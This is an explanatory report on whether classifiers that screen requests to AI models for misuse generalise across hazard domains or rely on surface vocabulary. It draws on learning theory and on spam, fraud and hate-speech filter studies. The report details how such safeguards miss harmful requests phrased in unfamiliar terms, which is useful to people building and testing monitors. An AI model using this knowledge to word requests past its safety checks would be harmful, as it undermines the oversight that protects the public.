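# Do AI misuse detectors transfer across hazard domains, or do they learn surface cues?

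## What misuse detectors do and what transfer would mean

A misuse detector is a classifier that scores requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, for harmful use. Developers run these detectors alongside their models to catch people who want help with things like building a weapon or breaking into computers. When a detector flags a request or answer, the system may block the answer or hold it for a second check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the detectors that Google DeepMind developed for its own models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues observe that training a model to refuse harmful requests is not robust enough by itself.

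A hazard domain is a field of possible harm, such as biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or fraud, with its own vocabulary and experts. A detector's training data covers some domains well and others thinly or not at all, so it matters whether a detector trained on, say, cybersecurity requests also recognises harmful intent in chemistry. *Transfer* is how well a detector works, unchanged, on kinds of data missing from its training. A detector may transfer because it has learned something that harmful requests have in common. If it has instead learned surface cues, which are words, phrasings or formats that go with the harmful label in the training data but don't make a request harmful, there is little reason to expect it to work elsewhere.

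### From text to decision

A guard model is a separate language model that developers train on labelled examples to mark text as safe or unsafe. It outputs a label, or a probability of "unsafe" that serves as the score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related design, a "safety reasoner" that places a response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if its category is high-risk.

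An LLM judge does the same job without the special training. Kramár and colleagues append the user's text to a fixed prompt, send both to a general-purpose model and parse the reply as a yes or no, with no intermediate score. What counts as harmful then depends on the prompt's wording and the model's general training. The wording may matter less than expected, since eight alternative prompts brought no significant improvement.

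An activation probe never touches the text itself. As a language model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. These lists are the model's internal states, or activations, and the probe is a small classifier on top of them. In the simplest version, the score is

score = σ( (1/n) · Σ w·xⱼ + b )

where xⱼ is the internal state at token j, n is the number of tokens, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until harmful examples score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe flags the request. All this is very cheap, because the monitored model has to compute its internal states anyway.

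Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, uses an even simpler method. He averages a model's internal states over 100 harmful requests and over 100 harmless ones, then takes the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new request's score is how far its internal state lies along that direction. This calculation does not distinguish harmful intent from any other property that differs between the two sets.

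Developers often chain detectors together. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to an LLM judge. With the judge handling about 8% of the traffic, the pair made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars are wide. OpenAI's chain begins with a fast classifier that only determines whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, and the safety reasoner then examines the conversations it flags. A topic classifier can reasonably rely on vocabulary, but it is a problem if a later detector, which is supposed to tell harm from legitimate work, relies on the same words.

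### Topic, action and authorisation

A request's topic doesn't determine the action it asks for, the asker's purpose, or whether the asker has permission. In an example from Schwarz, an employee on an incident-response team asks for help analysing a malicious program found on the company's network, and someone else asks for help deploying the same program on machines he has no right to touch. The topic is the same and most of the technical terms may be too, but the correct labels are opposite. Schwarz writes the label as a function of three things, H = h(T, I, C): the text, the intent, and the context of use, which includes the asker's role, the target and the authorisation.

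The requested action, at least, is in the text. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four requests that open with nearly the same instruction to scan a private codebase. The first is to find syntax errors. The second is to find security vulnerabilities, which is ordinary defensive work but could also be the start of a break-in. The third is to write exploits for any vulnerabilities found, and the fourth is to find targets and attack them. The framework rates the contribution to an attack from almost nothing for the first request to near-full automation for the fourth.

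Purpose is harder to judge because the only evidence of it is what the user says. Linder and colleagues found that three frontier models refused one request and carried out another that differed only in its preamble. They conclude that nobody can reliably deduce intent from the request alone, so their experts labelled requests by technical substance and ignored the stated purpose. Similarly, OpenAI centred GPT-5's safety training on whether the output is safe instead of on a yes-or-no judgement of the user's intent. Schwarz includes intent and authorisation in his definition of the right label, but he tests the request as expressed. The meaning of "harmful" therefore varies somewhat between studies, and a detector can do well by one definition and badly by another.

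The text of a request usually doesn't show whether the user is authorised, and developers check this by other means. OpenAI vets security professionals and gives them wider access through its Daybreak Blue programme. GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that called for proof-of-concept exploits under the default safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders use such exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. Anthropic likewise offered a small group of defenders Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as its public Claude Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. If the right response to the same words depends on who typed them, no detector can get every case right from the text alone, however well it transfers.

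### Error rates and base rates

The *true-positive rate* is the share of harmful items that the detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI used the same monitor design in biology and cybersecurity and reported true-positive rates of 94.8% and 80.6%, respectively. The test cases were deliberately hard, and the cybersecurity set may have been harder, so the gap is weak evidence that the monitor works worse in cybersecurity.

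Both rates depend on the *threshold*, the score above which the detector flags an item. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but raises more false alarms. Schwarz sets the threshold so that about 95% of a calibration set of harmful requests score above it. Researchers use the *AUROC* to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

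For a detector to transfer in the sense that matters to users, its threshold must also work in the new domain. A high AUROC doesn't show this, because AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. If every harmful request in the new domain scores 0.9, every harmless one scores 0.7, and the threshold from the old domain is 0.5, the AUROC is 1 but the detector flags every request.

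Because misuse is rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches about 90 of the harmful requests but also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999 false alarms. Under 1% of its 10,089 alarms are correct. For even half of them to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.009%, or one harmless request in 11,000.

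This is why, when choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. False alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions got a twenty-fifth of the weight of those on ordinary traffic. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary harmless prompts and 6.71% of short harmless cybersecurity ones. A single overall false-positive rate would hide that difference, and the people wrongly flagged more often are largely security professionals and students.

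False alarms do less harm if an alarm only leads to a closer look. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system whose first stage escalates an exchange instead of refusing it, so a weak detector that takes little compute can flag a larger share of traffic. In the example above, suppose that a second detector with the same error rates examines all 10,089 alarms, and that its mistakes are independent of the first one's. About 81 true and 100 false alarms would remain, so nearly 45% would now be correct. But independence is a strong assumption. If both stages respond to the same vocabulary, the second will mostly repeat the first one's mistakes.

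### Shifts and shortcuts

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. In one kind, called covariate shift, the mix of requests changes but the label for any given request stays the same. Kramár and colleagues created this shift in their tests by taking ordinary training prompts from one Google product and test prompts, all about coding, from another.

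Base rates can also shift. If harmful requests rise from 100 to 1,000 per million, the share of alarms that are correct rises from under 1% to about 8%, even if the detector's true- and false-positive rates stay the same.

The third kind of shift is a change in the relationship between input and label, which is called *concept drift* when it happens over time. A policy change alone can cause it. For example, Anthropic designed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5.1 to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as those of Fable 5, except that they allow vulnerability discovery in source code. An identical request for vulnerability discovery can therefore have a different label under the new policy.

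A detector that relies on a few cues can run into this last problem even when policy doesn't change. In cybersecurity, "payload" often means the part of a malicious program that does the damage. In gene therapy, it means the useful material that a carrier delivers to a cell. The correct label for each full request stays the same, but a word that suggested misuse in the first field suggests legitimate work in the second. Moving to a new hazard can bring all three kinds of shift at once, so a drop in performance isn't enough by itself to identify which of them caused it.

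*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the standard account of how a classifier comes to rely on such cues. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on test data resembling the training data but fails when the data differ systematically. In its toy example, a neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are always in the other two corners, so the network learns to classify by position. It does very well on new pictures with the same layout but is reduced to guessing when the shapes are moved.

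Shape, size and position all solved the original task, so testing the network on similar pictures could not have revealed which of them it was using. A similar problem occurs in real applications. One classifier appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly by a metal token in the image. This helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets don't solve the problem, because they contain the biases too.

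Misuse detectors can also rely on shortcuts in their data. Schwarz trained a classifier on 100 harmful requests and 100 everyday ones, using only words and word pairs as features. It reached an AUROC of 0.976 on a broad test set but fell close to chance on matched pairs, where a harmful and a harmless request share a topic and similar wording. An activation probe's score of 0.98 on the same broad test therefore does not show whether the probe has learned more about harm than this classifier did.

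### Two hypotheses

The general-marker hypothesis is that detectors learn signs of malicious planning that recur across hazards. These could include a named target, concealment from the victim or the authorities, the acquisition of means such as materials or access, and a series of steps towards a harmful end. The vocabulary hypothesis is that detectors learn the technical terms of the hazards in their training data and the incidental format of the harmful examples. The two hypotheses lead to different predictions in three cases.

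| Test | If detectors learn general markers | If detectors learn vocabulary and format |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests from an unseen hazard | The true-positive rate stays near its old level | It falls sharply, unless the hazards share terms |
| A harmless expert conversation in a familiar hazard | Few false alarms | Many false alarms |
| A request reworded with its meaning intact | The score barely moves | The score moves with the words |

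The results of all these tests are hard to interpret. Biology and chemistry share a good deal of laboratory language, so a detector that transfers from one to the other might be relying on vocabulary alone. Transfer from biology to fraud would be much stronger evidence that it had learned something more general. Failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because a harmful request may contain no general markers of misuse. OpenAI expects a novice's main route to biological or chemical harm to be persistent probing, with repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. Any single message in such an exchange could be a technical question that mentions no target or plan.

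Only some false alarms on harmless expert conversations are evidence that a detector relies on vocabulary. An authorised penetration test, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems, has a named target, an effort to avoid notice and a sequence of steps, so both hypotheses predict a false alarm. A question about how a famous past breach worked uses the same vocabulary but involves no planning, so a false alarm on it does point to vocabulary. Kramár and colleagues' probe had a 6.71% false-positive rate on harmless cybersecurity prompts, which include questions of this sort, code reviews and exercises for learners. That rate is nearly ten times the one for ordinary prompts, which suggests that the topic has some effect, but it is still low enough to suggest that the probe uses more than the topic. However, the probe's training data also contained harmless cybersecurity prompts,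 so it could have learned these exceptions one hazard at a time.

Both hypotheses can be partly true of the same detector. A probe adds up weighted evidence, and it can give some weight to concealment and some to the names of tools. Such a detector would lose part of its accuracy on an unseen hazard, but so would one that relied only on vocabulary, if the new hazard shared half its terms with the old one.

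## What learning theory says about moving a detector to a new domain

Learning theory is the mathematical study of what an algorithm can learn from examples. One of its results gives an upper limit on a classifier's error rate in a domain absent from its training data. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves the standard version. The work was motivated by cases like a spam filter for a new user's mailbox, but the result holds for any classifier with two labels, including harmful and harmless.

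### The bound

The *source* domain supplies the labelled training data and the *target* domain is the new one. For every detector in a chosen class, such as all linear classifiers over word counts,

target error ≤ source error + ½·d + λ

plus an allowance for estimating d from finite samples, which shrinks as the samples grow.

Source error is the share of source inputs that the detector labels wrongly, and an ordinary held-out test measures it. The *divergence* d describes how different the two domains are for detectors of this class. Two detectors may disagree with each other more often in one domain than in the other, and d is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate over all pairs in the class. A difference between the domains that no detector in the class can pick up, such as punctuation when the detectors only count words, adds nothing to d. The *joint error* λ is the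 lowest sum of source and target error that any single detector in the class achieves.

The proof compares our detector with the best joint detector, the one that achieves λ. In the target domain, our detector can be wrong only where the best joint detector is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½·d higher in the target domain than in the source domain. In the source domain, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Our detector's target error is therefore at most its source error, plus ½·d, plus the best joint detector's errors in the two domains, which sum to λ.

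Estimating d requires no harm labels. A developer collects requests from both domains, marks each with its domain and trains a classifier to tell the domains apart. If that classifier is wrong on a share e of fresh examples, the estimate is d ≈ 2(1 − 2e). Guessing (e = 0.5) gives 0 and perfect separation (e = 0) gives 2. The estimate tends to be too low, because a better domain classifier might exist and because the full definition of d covers disagreements between pairs of detectors.

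Ben-David and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews, with classifiers that labelled a review positive or negative from its words and word pairs. With clothing as the target, error was higher for source products at a greater estimated distance. But for books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above ½, so the bound guaranteed nothing better than guessing. The same theory also gives a number of labelled target examples beyond which even unlimited source data would make the results worse. For values close to those of the review experiment, that number was about 3,130. If the analogy holds, a team with a few thousand labelled chemistry requests may get a better detector by leaving out its cybersecurity ones.

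Because misuse is rare, a detector that flags nothing makes very few errors on live traffic. A detector can therefore have a low upper bound on its error rate there and still miss every attack. Most of the examples below avoid this problem by giving harmful and harmless requests equal weight.

### Why the joint error decides the matter

In the review experiment, λ was small enough to ignore because words of praise express praise for any product. But a technical word can indicate harm in one domain and harmlessness in another. Suppose "payload" appears in 95% of harmful cybersecurity requests and 5% of harmless ones, and the figures are reversed in gene therapy. A detector that looks only for this word can flag requests that contain it, flag requests that don't, flag everything, or flag nothing. With balanced classes, each rule's error rates in the two domains add up to 100%, so λ is 1 and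 the bound allows any target error.

A richer class of detectors can avoid this by also using the surrounding text to treat "payload" differently in the two fields, which lowers λ. But a low λ only means that the class contains a detector that works well in both fields. The cybersecurity data contain nothing from which to learn the gene-therapy rule, so there is no particular reason to expect training on those data alone to produce that detector.

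Unlike d, λ can't be estimated without labels from the new domain. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labels to measure it accurately wouldn't need to adapt an old classifier. So a developer who uses a domain classifier and finds that two hazards look similar has only estimated d, and λ may still be large.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhilin Zhao, 2026) gives a related impossibility proof. Suppose two versions of the target domain differ only in having opposite labels on a set of inputs that never occur in the source domain. The training data are identical for both, so the learner produces the same detector, which must do badly on at least one of them. The proof assumes that the labels on the new inputs could be anything. Under the general-marker hypothesis, that assumption is false, because harmful requests share signs such as concealment across hazards, and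 this partly fixes the labels on an unseen hazard in advance. Theory alone can't establish whether harmful requests do share such signs, because that is an empirical fact about misuse.

### A two-feature example

A hypothetical example shows how a detector with excellent test results can fail. In this example, half of all requests are harmful. In the training domain, the presence of a hazard word agrees with the correct label 95% of the time, and a feature that marks a harmful action agrees with it 85% of the time. A learner that can use only one feature will use the hazard word, because that gives 5% error instead of 15%.

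The word never occurs in the new domain, so the word detector labels every request harmless. It is right on half the requests and wrong on every harmful one. A detector that used the action feature would still be right 85% of the time.

A detector that uses both features still flags nothing in the new domain. This assumes that the features err independently and that the detector weights each by the natural logarithm of the odds that it is right. The word then gets a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 and the action ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.7. The detector adds each feature's weight when the feature is present, subtracts it when absent, and flags scores above zero. In the new domain the word is always absent, so the score is −2.9 plus or minus 1.7, which is below zero whether or not the action is present.

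| Detector | Accuracy, training domain | Accuracy, new domain | Harmful requests caught, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Action only | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Both features | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Both features, threshold lowered to −3 | 90% | 85% | 85% |

The two-feature detector has an AUROC of 0.85 in the new domain, because harmful requests still tend to score higher than harmless ones (−1.2 against −4.7). Only its threshold is wrong, and a modest number of labelled examples would be enough to reset it. The word-only detector gives every request in the new domain the same score, so no threshold can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Both detectors catch no harmful requests, so the catch rate can't distinguish these failures, and it is worth finding out which one has occurred before retraining.

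### Why training favours the simpler feature

In the example, training favored the word because it was the better predictor. Neural networks can also learn to rely on a simpler feature over one that predicts better. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes with it. One piece is enough if all positives lie on one side, but the boundary needs several if positives and negatives alternate in bands.

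One experiment joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs, so that a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Either half was nearly enough to tell the two classes apart, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Networks trained on the joined pictures relied only on the digits. Randomly swapping the photographs did not change their predictions, but randomly swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

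A harsher version used artificial data in which the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy and each complex feature allowed 100%. The networks learned the complex features perfectly when the simple one was absent, but when it was present they scored about 95% on test data and fell to about 50% when the researchers scrambled it. Relying on the simple feature therefore lowered their accuracy by five points even on data from the training distribution. An extensive search over training settings didn't change this. Shah and colleagues also proved that in a network with one hidden layer, gradient descent, the standard training method, puts nearly all the useful weight on the simple feature.

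These datasets were built to show the effect, but even on them it can be avoided. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to get networks to use the photographs in the digit-and-photograph task.

By analogy, a hazard word is about the simplest text feature, whereas a harmful action usually depends on how a verb, an object and a target combine. A network trained from scratch on misuse data would probably learn to rely on the words. But most misuse detectors start from a pretrained language model, so which features are simple depends on what that model already computes. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its *availability*, roughly how easily a network can extract it, and finds that networks can rely on a more available feature even when it is less predictive. In its theory, this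 shortcut bias is inevitable for a nonlinear network with one hidden layer but not for a linear one.

Linear models, including many activation probes, can still learn spurious features. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a linear model in a setting where a core feature always matches the label and a spurious one matches it with probability α. The spurious feature dominates when its strength, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds that of the core feature. At α = 0.95, it needs to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature. The simplest probes may be especially vulnerable to such features. According to *Position* (2026), a review of research on training dynamics, networks learn differences between class averages before more complex statistics. Schwarz's direction is the difference between the average harmful and average harmless states,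 so it captures only what networks learn first.

More data may or may not help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression: a network behaves as if it were choosing the rule with the lowest total cost,

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained

where N is the number of training examples. With few examples the description dominates and the simple rule wins. Suppose that the action feature were right 99% of the time against the word's 95%, but took 1,000 more bits to describe. It would save about 0.21 bits per example, so the switch would come at roughly 4,900 examples. With the original 85% it would never come. The word would be both cheaper and more accurate, and more data of the same kind would only entrench it.

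Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits, where the digit's shape was the reliable feature and its colour the shortcut. Across their configurations, predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. When each image carried one of many watermarks specific to its environment, networks with enough data made a second switch in the wrong direction, from the digit's shape to the watermarks. In a misuse dataset, the writing habits of whoever produced the harmful examples for each hazard could play the same role as the watermarks. On the other hand, pretraining may already have encoded much of the action feature, so a detector would need less data to make the useful switch. This is the best theoretical reason to expect detectors built on language models to transfer better than older text classifiers.

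### Removing domain information

If the trouble is that a detector uses features peculiar to one domain, an obvious remedy is to train those features away. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, designed a method around the bound. It keeps source error low while making the domains hard to tell apart, and needs labelled source data but only unlabelled target data. For a misuse detector it would work like this:

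1. A feature extractor turns each request into a list of numbers.
2. A label predictor takes the numbers for the labelled source requests and learns to separate harmful from harmless.
3. A domain classifier takes the numbers for source and target requests alike and learns to tell which domain each came from.
4. Training adjusts the extractor to lower the label predictor's loss and *raise* the domain classifier's. A "gradient reversal layer" between the extractor and the domain classifier does this by flipping the sign of the correction signal on its way back.
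5. These updates repeat until the domain classifier does little better than guessing. The developer then discards it and runs the extractor and label predictor on the new domain.

This would work in the two-feature example. The word occurs in half of the training requests and none of the new ones, so a domain classifier that uses it is wrong only 25% of the time, and d is about 1. The action feature occurs in half of the requests in both domains, so it doesn't help tell the domains apart. Pressure to hide the domain would therefore remove the word feature and keep the action feature.

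The method doesn't control λ, though, and can increase it. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a worst-case example. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and are positive above −½. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1½. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" is right everywhere, so λ starts at 0. Suppose the extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains now fill the range from 0 to 1 and are indistinguishable, but the source positives are in the upper half and the target positives are in the lower half. Any classifier that is right about a point in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so λ rises to 1, and a classifier with perfect source accuracy gets every target input wrong.

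### When base rates differ

That case depends on an unlucky choice of extractor. Zhao and colleagues' more general result requires only that the base rates differ, which they nearly always do in misuse detection. When alignment is perfect, the extracted features have the same distribution in both domains, so the detector must flag the same share of requests in each. Suppose half of the training requests are harmful, but only one in 10,000 requests in the new domain is. A detector that makes no mistakes in training flags half of the requests there, so it also flags half of the new requests, and at least 49.99% of all new requests are false alarms.

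The full proof also covers imperfect alignment. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

1. Go from the true label rates in the source to the true label rates in the target by way of the detector's predictions in each domain. The direct distance is at most the sum of the three legs.
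2. The middle leg joins the predictions in one domain to those in the other. The detector computes its predictions from the extracted features, and processing can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so this leg is at most the distance between the feature distributions.
3. Each outer leg joins true labels to predictions within one domain, and is at most the square root of the error there.
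4. Rearranging and squaring gives

source error + target error ≥ ½ (D_labels − D_features)²

where D_labels is the distance between the label rates and D_features the distance between the feature distributions. The inequality applies when D_labels is the larger. Better alignment shrinks D_features and so raises the minimum total error. If source error is also falling, the target has to absorb the difference.

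In the two-feature example, if 10% of requests in the new domain are harmful instead of half, the action feature occurs in 22% of new requests, compared with 50% of training requests. The feature therefore also helps distinguish the domains, so domain-adversarial training starts to suppress it, even though it is the only feature that would have transferred.

Zhao and colleagues saw a matching pattern when they moved digit classifiers between three datasets with different label distributions. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls algorithms of this type "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. Reweighting the training data to match the new base rate would remove this obstacle, but a developer about to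 cover a new hazard seldom knows that rate.

### What the bounds leave open

In a more recent framework, *testable learning with distribution shift*, the learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and must either certify a classifier for the target or reject the target altogether. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks without assuming anything about the target distribution. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) relates this framework to a finer-grained one in which the classifier abstains on single inputs. A developer could use the first approach to hold a detector back from a new hazard, and the second to pass unfamiliar requests to another check. However, the 2025 certificate only guarantees an error near the best achievable training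 error plus λ. If the meaning of the vocabulary reverses between two hazards, λ can be so large that even a valid certificate guarantees nothing useful.

The bound may also be a poor fit for guard models. It describes a learner with data from the source domain and perhaps some from the target, whereas a guard model's pretraining data usually includes plenty of chemistry before anyone trains it on cybersecurity requests. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) concludes that existing domain-adaptation theory is insufficient for analysing pretrained models.

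The larger gap is that the bound doesn't depend on which features a detector uses. If the class in the balanced two-feature example contains only the word detector and the action detector, they disagree on 18.5% of training requests and 50% of new ones, so ½·d is 0.315. The action detector has the lower combined error, 15% in each domain, so λ is 0.30. The ceiling on target error is then 0.665 for the word detector and 0.765 for the action detector, while their actual target errors are 0.50 and 0.15. Both ceilings hold, but the worse detector has the lower ceiling because its source error, the only term that differs, is lower. Finding out which kind of detector one has requires data from outside the training distribution, which *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses to test malicious-prompt classifiers.

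## What happened when spam, fraud and abuse filters were moved

Email providers, card companies and social networks have been moving classifiers into new settings for about twenty years, and several teams have measured how much performance the classifiers lost. Like AI misuse data, the training data for these filters contained both real signs of bad intent and accidental patterns.

### The 2006 spam challenge

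An email provider wants its spam filter to work for a new customer who hasn't labelled any messages. Bickel explained in *ECML-PKDD Discovery Challenge 2006*, the call for entries to a competition on this problem, that such a filter has to learn from public sources, such as newsgroup messages and mail sent to "spam traps". These are email addresses hidden on web pages, where people can't see them but spammers' software collects them. Entrants trained filters on public mail, and the organisers scored the filters on individual users' inboxes.

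Mojdeh describes the data in a thesis on personal spam filters. Task A had 4,000 labelled messages and three unlabelled inboxes of 2,500 messages each. Task B had 100 labelled messages and 15 unlabelled inboxes of 400 each. Half of the labelled mail was spam from blacklisted servers, and the rest was legitimate mail from a public collection and from newsletters. The organisers replaced every word with a number and discarded word order, so entrants couldn't use the words' meanings.

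In the organisers' practice data, ordinary spam filters made far more errors on a mailbox they had not been trained on. Pfahringer, in *A semi-supervised Spam mail detector*, trained a support vector machine, then a standard text classifier. It mislabelled 0.95% of held-out messages from the training collection and 20.56% of messages in another mailbox. The error rate of naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word separately, rose from 3.1% to 51.2%, no better than random guessing, since half of the mail was spam. Pfahringer suspected that, with over 100,000 word features available, the classifiers had been fitted to a subset that happened to work in one mailbox.

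The winning entries all used the unlabelled mail in the new inbox. The Task A winner, which Junejo, Yousaf and Karim describe in *A Two-Pass Statistical Approach for Automatic Personalized Spam Filtering*, worked like this:

1. Count how often each word occurs in public spam and in public legitimate mail. Keep the words with a large difference and weight them by the ratio of the two counts.
2. Label the messages in the new inbox with these weights.
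3. Count again, this time in the inbox, as if the labels from step 2 were correct.
4. Score the inbox with the new weights.

The entry's average AUROC was 0.951 according to Mojdeh and 0.954 according to its makers. Pfahringer came second with 0.949. His method trained a new classifier for every message, using only the words in that message, and then adjusted the scores so that similar messages got similar labels. Filters that used only the labelled mail scored about 0.85. After the competition, Junejo and colleagues found better settings on the practice data and reached 0.988.

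Cormack, in *Harnessing Unlabeled Examples through Iterative Application of Dynamic Markov Modeling*, won Task B by labelling the inboxes and retraining on those labels five times. Each round started with the messages whose labels were most certain. The average AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.946, and all 15 inboxes improved. In Task A, the same procedure improved two inboxes but lowered the third's AUROC from 0.849 to 0.804. Cormack tried several explanations and could only conclude that some of the Task A mail was materially different from the rest.

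Learning from one's own guesses turned out to be less reliable than the challenge suggested. Mojdeh and Cormack, in *Semi-supervised spam filtering*, tried it on mail from the TREC Spam Track, a more realistic series of filter evaluations, and found that it usually made filters worse. Mojdeh's thesis gives the results as the area above the curve, converted here to AUROC:

| Training mail → test mail | Logistic regression, labelled mail only | Same, plus its own guesses | Support vector machine, labelled mail only | Same, plus unlabelled mail |
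|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2007 messages → later ones on the same server | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 0.9997 | 0.998 |
| Some users → other users on the same server | 0.990 | 0.893 | 0.989 | 0.757 |
| 2005 collection → 2007 collection | 0.822 | 0.570 | 0.765 | 0.869 |

In the labelled-only columns, which are more useful here, changing the users on one server lowered AUROC by about a hundredth, while changing the collection lowered it by around a fifth. The 2005 collection consists of older mail from the energy company Enron, so the filter may have learned to treat the names of Enron's staff and its business as signs of legitimate mail, which would not help on someone else's server in 2007. The comparison can't separate the effects of time, users and source, because all three changed at once.

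Base rates explain part of the damage from unlabelled mail. The support vector machine in the last column needs an assumption about what share of the unlabelled messages is spam. When Mojdeh gave it the true share, its AUROC on other users' mail rose from 0.757 to 0.981, still slightly below the 0.989 it reached without the unlabelled mail. Every collection in the 2006 challenge was half spam, which removed this problem. Zhao and colleagues identified the same weakness in their proof about aligned features.

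Machine-made labels can still be useful. In *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, Cormack and Mojdeh trained personal filters on a commercial filter's output, and the personal filters outperformed the commercial one. Filters trained on the user's own corrections outperformed it by somewhat more.

### Card fraud in a new country or channel

When a card company enters a new market, it has to decide what to do with its old fraud model. *Transfer Learning Strategies for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Lebichot, Verhelst and colleagues, 2021) compared 15 methods for online payments when moving from one European country to a neighbouring one. Over the same 183 days, the old country had about 143 million transactions, 0.13% of them fraudulent, and the new one had 60 million, 0.21% of them fraudulent. The main measure was how many of each day's top 100 alerts pointed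 to compromised cards, because the company's investigators can check about 100 a day.

Using the old neural network unchanged gave the worst results of all. The move was mild, since both countries had the same 23 features and their frauds looked much alike in plots of the most informative ones.

The best method depended on how many transactions in the new country had labels. With few or none, naive Bayes trained only on data from the old country did best. With more labels, methods trained on data from both countries did better. A weighted average of the two approaches matched or beat every alternative of its type at every level of labelling. Domain-adversarial training was also among the 15 methods, but Lebichot and colleagues don't list it among the best.

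Many methods needed a simple adjustment to the features, which replaces each value from the old country with the value of the same rank in the new one. For example, a purchase larger than 90% of purchases in the old country gets the amount that exceeds 90% of purchases in the new country. A purchase's size relative to others in its market evidently transferred better than its amount in euros. The adjustment requires transactions from the new country but no fraud labels.

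The same group had already moved a model from online to in-person payments in 2019, with full labels in both channels. *Transfer Learning for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Siblini, Coter and colleagues, 2021) describes the wider project between the Free University of Brussels and the payment company Worldline, which covered moves between channels and between countries. For production, the team combined a model trained on the old setting with one trained on both settings. This improved detection by around 15% over reusing a model without adaptation. The paper gives only one figure for the whole project, so we can't tell from it whether a change of channel is harder than a change of country.

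These papers compare methods, and neither tests which features carried over. Lebichot and colleagues left out the cardholder's location because it would have differed between the countries by definition. The rank adjustment's success makes it plausible that other relative measures also transfer well, especially those that compare a payment with the same customer's past. A thief is likely to depart from the cardholder's habits in any country, even if those habits vary between countries. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020), a survey, points out that transaction features usually leave out the customer's history, so engineers have to add it. *Adapted tree boosting for Transfer Learning* (2020) uses data from five countries with 48 engineered features, some of which describe how consistent a user's behaviour is.

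### Abusive language

Abuse filters are the closest precedent for misuse detectors because both have to distinguish harmful from innocent uses of the same words. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) re-examined two methods with the best reported results on Twitter data. Arango and colleagues note that classifiers had reported F1 scores above 93% when the training and test posts came from the same dataset. F1 combines the true-positive rate with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. Social networks, meanwhile, were still struggling to detect hate speech automatically.

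The gap arose partly because a few prolific users had written much of the hateful material. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising their style and favourite subjects in the test posts, without learning much about hate speech. Scores fell on other datasets. In an extended version of the paper, Arango and colleagues (2021) describe the near-perfect results as holding "only within specific datasets".

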